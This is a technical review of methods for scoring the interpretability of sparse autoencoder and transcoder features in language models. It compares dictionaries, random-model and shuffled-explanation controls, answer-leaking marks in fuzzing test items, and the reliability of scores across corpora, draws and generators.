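To grade a dictionary, researchers draw a random sample of its features, have a model explain each one, score the explanations and take the average. A larger sample lets them detect smaller differences between dictionaries. For the Gemma 2 9B features that Paulo and colleagues studied, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 if the scores are roughly normal. The standard error of the average is then 0.016 for a sample of 100 features and 0.005 for a sample of 1,000.

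Chanin (2026) measured this noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running SAEBench's explanation score, a form of detection, five times on the same Gemma dictionary with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two dictionaries get one run each, a gap of less than 0.016 could therefore be noise.

A plain average also gives every feature the same weight, however much of the model's activation it accounts for. Zhang and Wang call a feature's share of the total its dominance:

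$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}.$$

The sample covered over 28,000 features from more than 600 dictionaries, with each dictionary's features split into quarters by average dominance. The judge read an explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and ranked the passages by activation. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap remained after matching features by how often they activate, so the problem with dense features does not fully explain it.

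A gap of 2.3 points is small, but it can change which type of dictionary scores higher. TopK dictionaries keep a fixed number of the largest features at each token. Gated dictionaries decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. TopK leads by 63.1% to 59.5% when averaged over the four quarters, but Gated leads by 60.8% to 59.2% in the most dominant quarter. The Gated dictionaries had more features active at once under their default settings, which may account for some of this. The sample also amounts to fewer than 50 features per dictionary.

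### Size, location and neurons

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and from different parts of the model. They also scored ordinary neurons, keeping only the 32 most active at each token to make them sparse. The table gives median scores. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both tests.

| Source of the features | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
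| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Fuzzing and detection rank the dictionaries in the same order within each model, but the larger Gemma dictionary's advantage is the most doubtful difference in the table. Both Gemma dictionaries have about 40 features active per token, so the average density is about 0.24% in the small one and 0.03% in the large one. Random counterexamples are easier to reject for rarer features, which could produce a lead of three or four points by itself. In addition, the small dictionary would be slightly ahead if the rarely active features that never got a score were counted at chance level.

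The advantage of the residual stream over the MLP is also small, and it depends on the test. In the comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Llama's MLP features did much better than its residual-stream features on the input test and much worse on the output test. The tests differ in many ways, and the dictionaries probably do too, so the claim that residual-stream features are more interpretable applies at best to one kind of score.

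Neurons score 0.11 to 0.15 lower than the dictionaries in Gemma and 0.24 to 0.30 lower in Llama, far more than sampling noise could produce. Keeping 256 neurons per token instead of 32 left the scores the same or slightly lower. But each score is for one short explanation by Llama 3.1 70B, and a short phrase can't easily cover a neuron with several meanings. A better generator, or one that lists the meanings separately, might narrow the gap.

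### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output learns to rebuild that output from itself. A transcoder learns to predict the output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does as well as what it produces. If $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ its output, then

$$\hat y_{\text{SAE}} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 y+b_1)+b_2, \qquad \hat y_{\text{transcoder}} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

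A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, and the features represent the rest.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and skip transcoders on the same models and data. Each cell below gives the SAE's result, then the skip transcoder's. The last column is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP's real output.

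| Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 75% → 86% | 70% → 81% | 0.28 → 0.47 | 1.10% → 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78% → 90% | 73% → 84% | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.49% → 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77% → 86% | 72% → 79% | 0.34 → 0.44 | 1.50% → 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% → 85% | 76% → 80% | 0.35 → 0.44 | 1.60% → 0.53% |

The skip transcoder does better on all three explanation scores in every model, usually by a wide margin. Simulation and detection often disagree about individual explanations, so their agreement here is reassuring. However, simulation used only 50 features per dictionary and no inactive passages. The improvement in loss comes from the skip term. A plain transcoder for Pythia 160M scored almost as well on explanations but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE.

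Skip transcoders and SAEs differ little on other measures. They scored about the same on sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier on a few features to predict a label such as a text's language. The paper doesn't test steering, because the benchmarks its authors wanted to use need features that contain all the information at a position in the residual stream.

A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, and that alone may make its activations easier to describe, but it gives no particular reason to expect the features' effects to be easier to describe. The SAEs in this comparison were trained on MLP outputs, so the results don't show that transcoders beat SAEs trained on the residual stream.

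### Do explanation scores predict steering?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* is the largest direct test of this question. Xu Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 features each, covering three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They computed SAEBench's explanation score on 1,000 features from each SAE.

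For steering, they took 100 of those features and had the model answer ten instructions with each feature amplified by six different factors. They used five instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to grade it. The steering score was the combined AxBench rating.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of dictionary pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It was 0.30 over all 90 dictionaries, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The dictionary with the better explanation score therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

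Agreement was much better among the sparsest dictionaries:

| Features active per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_b$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | -0.22 | -0.05 |

Each column covers only 15 dictionaries, and two unrelated rankings of 15 items could produce any value from about -0.37 to 0.37 by chance. Only the first value clearly differs from zero, though the trend is suggestive. Most dictionaries in practical use have between 20 and 200 active features.

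These figures may not help much in choosing a dictionary. The 15 dictionaries in a column form 105 pairs, and 75 of those pairs combine dictionaries from different language models. If one model is both easier to explain and easier to steer, the correlation rises, but nobody chooses between a Gemma dictionary and a Qwen dictionary for the same model. Within a single model, $\tau_b$ was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.46 for Qwen. Those comparisons mix levels of sparsity, however, so the correlations could arise because both scores tend to be higher for sparser dictionaries. Someone choosing an architecture would want a comparison that fixes both the model and the sparsity, which none of the study's breakdowns does.

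A steering score from 100 features and five instructions is a rough estimate, and random error in either measure lowers the correlation. The true correlation between the two rankings may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.30.

### What changes after selecting features

Many features steer badly, so Xu Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly change the model's predictions. Their selection rule uses the average negative log probability of the $k$ likeliest next tokens,

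$$C_k(p)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j ,$$

and picks the features whose amplification changes $C_k$ most in either direction. They read a lower $C_k$ as greater confidence, but it can mean the opposite. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give 1.04, while the more confident 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55. This doesn't affect the selection, which ignores the sign.

Selecting features raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum of 2. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the score after selection comes from whichever of several feature subsets steered best for each dictionary.

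After selection, the reported $\tau_b$ is -0.07, with an interval from -0.20 to 0.07. This calculation replaces the steering score with its percentage gain from selection, so it does not establish the paper's interpretation that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes among the best steering features. If dictionary A has better explanations than dictionary B and a steering score of 0.20 to B's 0.10, and selection doubles both scores, the gains are identical but A's score is still twice B's.

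The result shows that explanation scores don't predict which dictionaries benefit most from selection. The scores may still predict which dictionaries steer best after selection. If the gain is unrelated to explanation quality, some of the original correlation should survive.

### SAEBench's other measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 200 dictionaries with eight measures, including the explanation score. The measures disagreed most clearly about the effect of dictionary size. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, explanation scores generally rose for every architecture, while a problem called feature absorption got worse.

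Absorption happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary can use one fewer active feature on pigs if its "pig" feature also represents "mammal" and its "mammal" feature activates only on other mammals. The "mammal" feature then looks like it detects all mammals but doesn't activate on pigs, and a reader wouldn't guess why.

Detection scores barely reflect absorption, in which a narrow feature such as "pig" fires in place of a broader one such as "mammals". The explanation "mammals" wrongly predicts that the broader feature will be active in passages about pigs, but random counterexamples rarely mention pigs, so the explanation's score hardly drops. The "pig" feature is specific and easy to explain. A larger dictionary with more such pairs can therefore have a higher average explanation score and be a less reliable guide to where the model represents mammals.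 Absorption increased only slightly with size in Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups.

For most architectures, larger dictionaries also scored worse on a second measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), but Matryoshka dictionaries generally improved as they grew. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to mix up two things, such as profession and gender. Researchers set the features most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then identifies professions.

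The disagreement with SCR became much weaker evidence after Chanin audited the benchmark. The audit used artificial activations built from known features, so Chanin could calculate how well a dictionary had recovered them. SCR's rank correlation with true quality was 0.65 when it removed ten features, but -0.64 when it removed 500. Even with ten features removed, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The audit didn't cover absorption, and it couldn't check the explanation score this way because artificial activations come with no text to explain.

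The best level of sparsity also depends on the score. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active features often help explanations, while more active features improve reconstruction, reduce absorption and help on RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

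Chanin compared the rankings of dictionaries from all the measures that carried enough signal. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 on a set of very different dictionaries and 0.08 on a set of similar ones. Noise alone could produce the second figure, even if the measures agreed perfectly about quality. If real differences between dictionaries make up a share $s$ of the variance in each of two such measures, and the rest is independent noise, their expected correlation is only $s$, or 0.1 when $s=0.1$.

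The similar dictionaries were four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the random variation between training runs, and the explanation score wasn't one of them. The explanation score therefore usually can't show whether a small design change makes a dictionary better, so there is little point in checking whether another measure agrees with it.

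*CE-Bench* (2025) ranks the TopK and p-anneal architectures highest for interpretability, in line with SAEBench. Some of this agreement is built in, because its formula includes a sparsity penalty whose size was tuned to best match the results of existing methods.

### Massive activations

The comparisons so far graded random features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how different the answer can be for features chosen by importance.

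Massive activations are a few enormous values that some language models produce at particular positions, often the first token. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. A TopK dictionary can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different one. These features then dominate the list of features whose removal harms the model's predictions most.

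In their study, Delisle and Tan changed one step of training. They removed each activation's component along the dominant direction, trained the dictionary on what was left, and added the component back to its output. They then scored explanations of the 100 most important features and of 100 random ones. The table shows results before and after the change, with Qwen 2.5 32B as generator and a Mistral model as scorer. Explanation scores are AUCs.

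| Model | Top 100 features | Random 100 features | Probing accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.755 | 78.8% → 79.7% | 0% → 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.789 → 0.818 | 78.9% → 79.3% | 0% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.819 → 0.805 | 79.4% → 79.3% | 32% → 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.832 → 0.806 | 80.5% → 80.8% | 77% → 75% |

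The increase from 0.551 to 0.732 in Pythia applies to about 1% of the dictionary. On random features, the score fell slightly. An ordinary dictionary grade would therefore have missed the improvement or even recorded a slight decline. The size of the increase also depends on the models used. With Mistral as generator and Qwen as scorer, the score rose less than half as much, from 0.669 to 0.743.

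Probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The probes classified short texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, using the 20 features that carried the most information about the label. Those need not be the features whose removal does the most damage, so fixing the features ranked highest for importance left little room for probing accuracy to improve.

The last column gives the success rate of edits to the important features. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 and copied their values from one sentence into another to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". They counted an edit only if a control edit left the verb unchanged. In Pythia and Qwen, the success rate rose along with the explanation scores. In Llama, the explanation score of the top features fell by 0.09, while the success rate stayed the same. So even for the same kind of feature,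 a change in explanation score did not reliably predict a change in usefulness.

### Grading features without explanations

A dictionary may score low because its features have no consistent meaning or because the generator described them badly. An explanation score can't distinguish these cases. Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by evaluating features without explanations.

In one version of intruder detection, the judge must find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's range, and all five have about the same number of highlighted tokens, so the judge can't find the intruder by counting. A judge who reliably picks out the intruder must have recognised something the other four share.

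People were right 65% of the time on 56 features from SmolLM2. Guessing alone would be right 20% of the time, so a score of 65% would result if people recognised the pattern in about 56% of trials and guessed in the rest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Intruder detection results are more useful alongside fuzzing scores, which also rely on highlighted tokens. If a feature scores well on intruder detection but badly on fuzzing, readers can recognise its pattern from examples, so the explanation is probably at fault. The generator may have missed the pattern, or the pattern may be hard to put into words. If the feature scores badly on both, it may have no consistent pattern, and rewriting the explanation is unlikely to help much.

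Poor results on both are weaker evidence, though. A feature with two unrelated meanings might produce two passages for each meaning, which would make the intruder hard to spot. An explanation that lists both meanings could still predict the feature's activations. The same could happen with the dense features that Sun and colleagues found to have a consistent meaning only within one document. As in detection, a judge can succeed at intruder detection with only a rough idea of what the feature responds to, because the intruder is usually an unrelated passage.

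The test can also show whether activation strength carries meaning. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B four passages from the top tenth of a feature's range and one from the bottom tenth. The feature was active in all five, but Llama picked out the bottom-tenth passage 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same feature therefore often look different.

Language models can do the judging, but not cheaply, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a small embedding model. It checks whether a new activating passage $q$ is closer to other activating passages $e_i^+$ than to inactive ones $e_i^-$:

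$$\Delta_+=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i \cos(q,e_i^+)-\sum_i \cos(q,e_i^-)\Big).$$

The score also includes a corresponding calculation for inactive passages. The score's correlation with the human results was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude on intruder detection. This is probably because a small embedding model is not very sensitive to which tokens are highlighted.

Both methods are useful for comparing dictionaries because they don't depend on the generator or its prompt, and van der Ben and colleagues found that choices like these affect scores more than the type of dictionary does. But the SmolLM2 study had only about 14 features from each of four dictionaries, too few to rank them. It also doesn't count how many features were recognisable but badly explained. Running intruder detection on the neurons and SAE features that Paulo and colleagues compared would show how much of the neurons'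 deficit comes from the neurons themselves and how much from describing each one in a single phrase.

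## Control tests and repeated scoring: what a score contains besides the explanation

An explanation can score well for reasons other than describing something the model has learned. To look for these reasons, researchers run control tests, in which they remove something that should affect the score, such as the model's training or the explanation itself, and check whether the score falls. They can also repeat the scoring with a change that shouldn't matter, such as using different passages, and check whether the score stays the same.

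### Untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took away the model's training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained dictionaries on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
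- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, at the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input)
- the trained model with new random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

The last version is a control that should fail, because a word no longer has a consistent representation inside the model. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 random features from each dictionary.

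In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. But the result depends on model size. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

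Why would a random network have features that are easy to explain? Even a random embedding is the same each time its token occurs. The random layers scramble it, but in much the same way every time, so the activations at every "tasks" stay fairly similar and a dictionary can devote a feature to them. Layer 24 of one randomised model has a feature like this. Heap and colleagues illustrate the idea with activations $x$ that are a sum of a few features $z$ plus noise:

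$$x = Dz+\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying a sum of a few features by a random matrix $W$ changes the features' directions, but the result is still a sum of the same few features. Their experiments with small non-linear networks suggest random layers may even make activations look sparser. These experiments don't settle which effect matters more in full-sized models.

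They also found a difference that the average scores had missed. If $q_v$ is token $v$'s share of a feature's total activation in its strongest passages, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$$

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token, and higher for one whose activation is spread over many. Average entropy rose through the layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones. In the randomised models, features with higher entropy also tended to have worse explanations. The trained model had some features with high entropy and good explanations, such as one in layer 20 that responds to parts of surnames like "Dunham" and "Jolie" and has a fuzzing AUC of 0.90.

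The fuzzing scores for the random models are reasonable, because a feature that responds to "tasks" does have a simple explanation and a score for explanations should reward it. But a high average score isn't evidence that the dictionary has found something the model learned. Random counterexamples may also have inflated the random models' scores. The generator described the "tasks" feature as nouns for responsibilities or jobs, and passages containing "duties" or "job" would have been a harder test of that description.

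### Random dictionaries and shuffled explanations

Paulo and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In the steering control described earlier, random directions in a trained model got lower intervention scores than real features, especially under strong interventions.

This is compatible with the result of Heap and colleagues because training the dictionary finds the structure. A random direction picks up a little of every pattern in the activations, whereas training searches for directions that respond to something consistent, some of which exist even in a random network. Another experiment by Heap and colleagues, on Pythia 1B, supports this. Dictionaries trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers than ones trained on a billion, and their scores dropped sharply in later layers. But a fully trained dictionary that was much too small scored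 about as well as a normal one, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Low explanation scores can therefore reveal an undertrained dictionary, but a dictionary with other serious faults can still score well.

Paulo and colleagues used intervention scores for this control, while Heap and colleagues used fuzzing and detection, so the comparison isn't exact. Intervention scoring might separate trained from random models better, because a random model's next-token predictions are close to meaningless, but Heap and colleagues didn't test this.

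| What is random | Result | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary's directions | Intervention scores lower than those of real features | Every direction's effect is equally easy to describe |
| The embedding at every occurrence of a token | Fuzzing and detection near chance | Any trained dictionary scores well |
| The model's weights | Fuzzing and detection often close to the trained model's | A high average proves that the model learned the features |
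| The pairing of explanations with features | Fuzzing and detection near chance | The scorer does well whatever the explanation says |

The last row is the most direct check on explanations. Random explanations scored 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Chen found that detection had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 with the right explanations and 0.50 when they were shuffled so that each feature got another feature's explanation.

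Shuffling explanations can miss a scorer that combines the explanation with some other clue. Suppose a scorer accepts a passage only if the explanation fits and the marks look right. With the wrong explanation, it would reject nearly everything, so its score would drop to chance. But the marks would still raise its score when the explanation was right. Someone has to examine the test items to find such clues.

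### Marks that give away the answer

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small, and looked for rules that could pass the test without using the explanation or the text. One rule accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

The rule works because of how the pipeline builds its test items. It cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, so the middle token nearly always gets a mark. In non-activating passages it places the marks at random but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in each of a feature's non-activating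 passages, and almost never on the middle token.

The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is activating. A non-activating passage gets as many marks as an average activating passage has active tokens, rounded up. Activating passages get fewer, because weakly active tokens don't reach the 30% threshold. Non-activating passages average 3.6 marks and activating passages average 1.9, and a rule that classifies passages only by counting marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

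Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens the scorer saw marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and inferred which version had run. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions were completely random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the middle one about 21% of the time, and the middle-token rule would drop to 0.880. It would then beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule's result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on positions.

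Similar cues appear in other test sets:

| Test items | What the rule uses | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current delphi code | Whether the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | – |

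The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Those passages are 127 tokens long and their strongest activation can fall anywhere, so the middle-token rule barely beats chance. The delphi code marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones. Classifying a passage as activating whenever that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of $\frac{1}{2}(0.957+1)$, or 0.978.

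Chen also derives a limit on every rule that uses only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the patterns of marks differ between activating and non-activating passages. It is 0 if the patterns have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. The remedy is to copy the marks for each non-activating passage from an activating passage of the same feature, which makes TV zero and limits any rule that uses only the marks to 0.5. Chen hasn't yet built a test this way.

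These rules show that the information is available, but not that language models use it. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each of the three scorers got at least 14 of them right, so there is no sign that they relied on the middle token. It is less clear whether they relied on the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

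### The order of the passages

Simulation has a related problem in the data that OpenAI released with its GPT-2 explanations. For each neuron, the files list the five most strongly activating passages before the others. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. Over 400 neurons, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

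Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it never saw the order of the passages. The result shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which passages are active, without knowing which tokens are. Top-and-random sampling makes this possible because the strongest passages differ so much from random ones.

It is possible to separate the two parts of the score exactly:

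$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} .$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passage averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens. If a predictor gives every token in a passage the same value, then $\hat\eta=1$ and its score is $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$. Since $\eta$ averaged 0.288 on these neurons, someone who knew only the average activation of each passage would have scored 0.288 on average, well above GPT-4.

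This also changes how to read comparisons between scorers. Jev, the commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences between tokens within a passage.

### Passages without the position cue

Chen built new test passages for 49 of the GPT-2 features to find out how much of a simulation score depends on the explanation. Each feature had five activating passages of 64 tokens, with the strongest activation at a random position, and five random passages.

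| Source of the predictions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, right explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |

On these passages, almost all of Jev's score of 0.331 depends on having the right explanation, and 0.285 of it comes from telling tokens apart within passages. Llama also uses the explanation, but its score isn't clearly better than the score from choosing the best position for each feature. But that comparison is harsh, because choosing those positions requires knowing the answers.

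Anyone repeating this will need the marker that the model expects at the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Without the marker, the first real token takes on very large values and receives most of the dictionary's activation.

Training on data with these cues is riskier than scoring on it. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict activations from explanations, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438. On the new passages, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193, so probably much of what it had learned was how Neuronpedia crops its passages.

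### Did the cue change the ranking of features?

A cue that raised every feature's score equally would do little harm to comparisons between features, so Chen tested whether the position cue changes which features score best. Before doing the analysis, Chen wrote down that the cue would count as harmful if Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the scores of a simple simulation rule, which predicts activity only at the middle token, than with Jev's scores on the new passages. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new passages, so the test did not show harm.

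That criterion could miss a fair amount of reordering. Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the scores from the new passages, and it detected harm every time only when the cue's weight reached 0.7. The correlation of 0.73 is also lower than the 0.89 to 0.93 that the noise in each set would allow, so the ranking did change somewhat. The cue may not have caused the change, because the stored passages are also shorter and fewer of them are random. These differences also make it hard to interpret the fall in Jev's average score from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones.

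Most of these features have two or more explanations on Neuronpedia, so Chen also checked whether the cue affects which one scores best. The top-scoring explanation differed between the stored and new passages for 13 of the 49 features (27%), but it also differed between random halves of the same set 25% to 31% of the time. With so few passages per feature, Jev couldn't reliably pick the better explanation even when nothing about the test had changed.

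### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues measured this kind of instability directly. They studied dictionaries for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Their four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the average-precision measure from *FADE*. Gemini Flash did all the scoring while they varied one setting at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
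- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages they used, with five draws in all
- the generator (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original explanation or one of three paraphrases)

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

The numerator is the variance between features that persists when the setting changes. The other term in the denominator is the variance in a single feature's score from one setting to another. If both have the same size, the ICC is 0.5. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, anything lower is poor and 0.75 or more is good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus:

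| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | -0.02, -0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | -0.01, -0.08 |
| Generator | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score, which suggests that these scores depend on its meaning. Changing the passages changes all four scores a lot. Some variation between corpora is legitimate, because a feature may mean something different in computer code, but that can't explain why scores differ between samples from the same corpus.

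The low ICC values for fuzzing are hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes the test in two ways. The main text and the prompt describe the usual test, in which the scorer judges marked tokens. An appendix describes a different task, in which the scorer sees passages with some tokens masked and predicts whether the original token would activate the feature. Average fuzzing scores were also only 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. When nearly every explanation scores about the same, there is little variance between features, so the ICC will be low even if the measurement error is small. Fuzzing scores in the Gemma study of Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 and were much more spread out, so fuzzing may well be more reliable there.

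Detection has a milder version of this problem. With ten passages of each kind and yes-or-no answers, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the experiment on draws, the standard deviation across features was 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical difference between two features amounts to one or two answers.

The paper defines the simulation score as the usual token-by-token correlation, but the prompt asks for one number per passage. If the experiment used that prompt, each score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 numbers. Its standard error would be 0.2 to 0.3 when the true correlation is near zero, about as large as the observed spread between features.

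Simulation's average score also varied widely across the five draws, from -0.12 to 0.52 in Pythia and from -0.13 to 0.46 in Apertus, with the draws in the same order in both models. Independent sampling for each feature couldn't shift an average over more than 150 features that far, so something common to all the features in a draw, such as the order of the passages, probably caused the shifts. The ICC for draws counts these shared shifts as unreliability, although they wouldn't affect a comparison of features within one draw. A rough correction using the published averages and standard deviations raises simulation's ICC to about 0.12 in Pythia and 0.04 in Apertus, which is still very poor.

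### Unstable lists of top features

Researchers often use scores to choose a few features for closer study, so Van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the ten best features under different settings. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of features on both by the number on at least one, then divided the result by the value expected from random lists. This ratio, the lift, is 1 when the lists overlap as much as expected by chance.

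| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.0 | 6.2, 4.5 | 1.7, 2.2 |
| Wording | 28, 44 | 43, 44 | 9, 12 | 43, 30 |

A lift of 43 means that two lists typically share nine of their ten features, while a lift of 1 means that they share fewer than one on average. Choosing the ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw was therefore no better than choosing ten at random for finding the features that would do best on another draw.

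The detection figures are harder to interpret because detection scores are coarse and produce many ties. If dozens of features tie for a place in the top ten, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which ones make the list. That could lower agreement between draws, or raise it between paraphrases if the software always lists tied features in the same order.

### Differences between dictionaries

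Van der Ben and colleagues also compared standard, Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries. BatchTopK dictionaries keep the largest feature activations across a whole batch of tokens. They expressed each difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation across features.

Which dictionary did better depended on the score. In Pythia, the Matryoshka dictionary did worse than the standard one on simulation ($d=-0.44$) and purity ($-0.10$), about the same on fuzzing ($0.01$), and better on detection, with a $d$ of about 0.19 according to the published averages.

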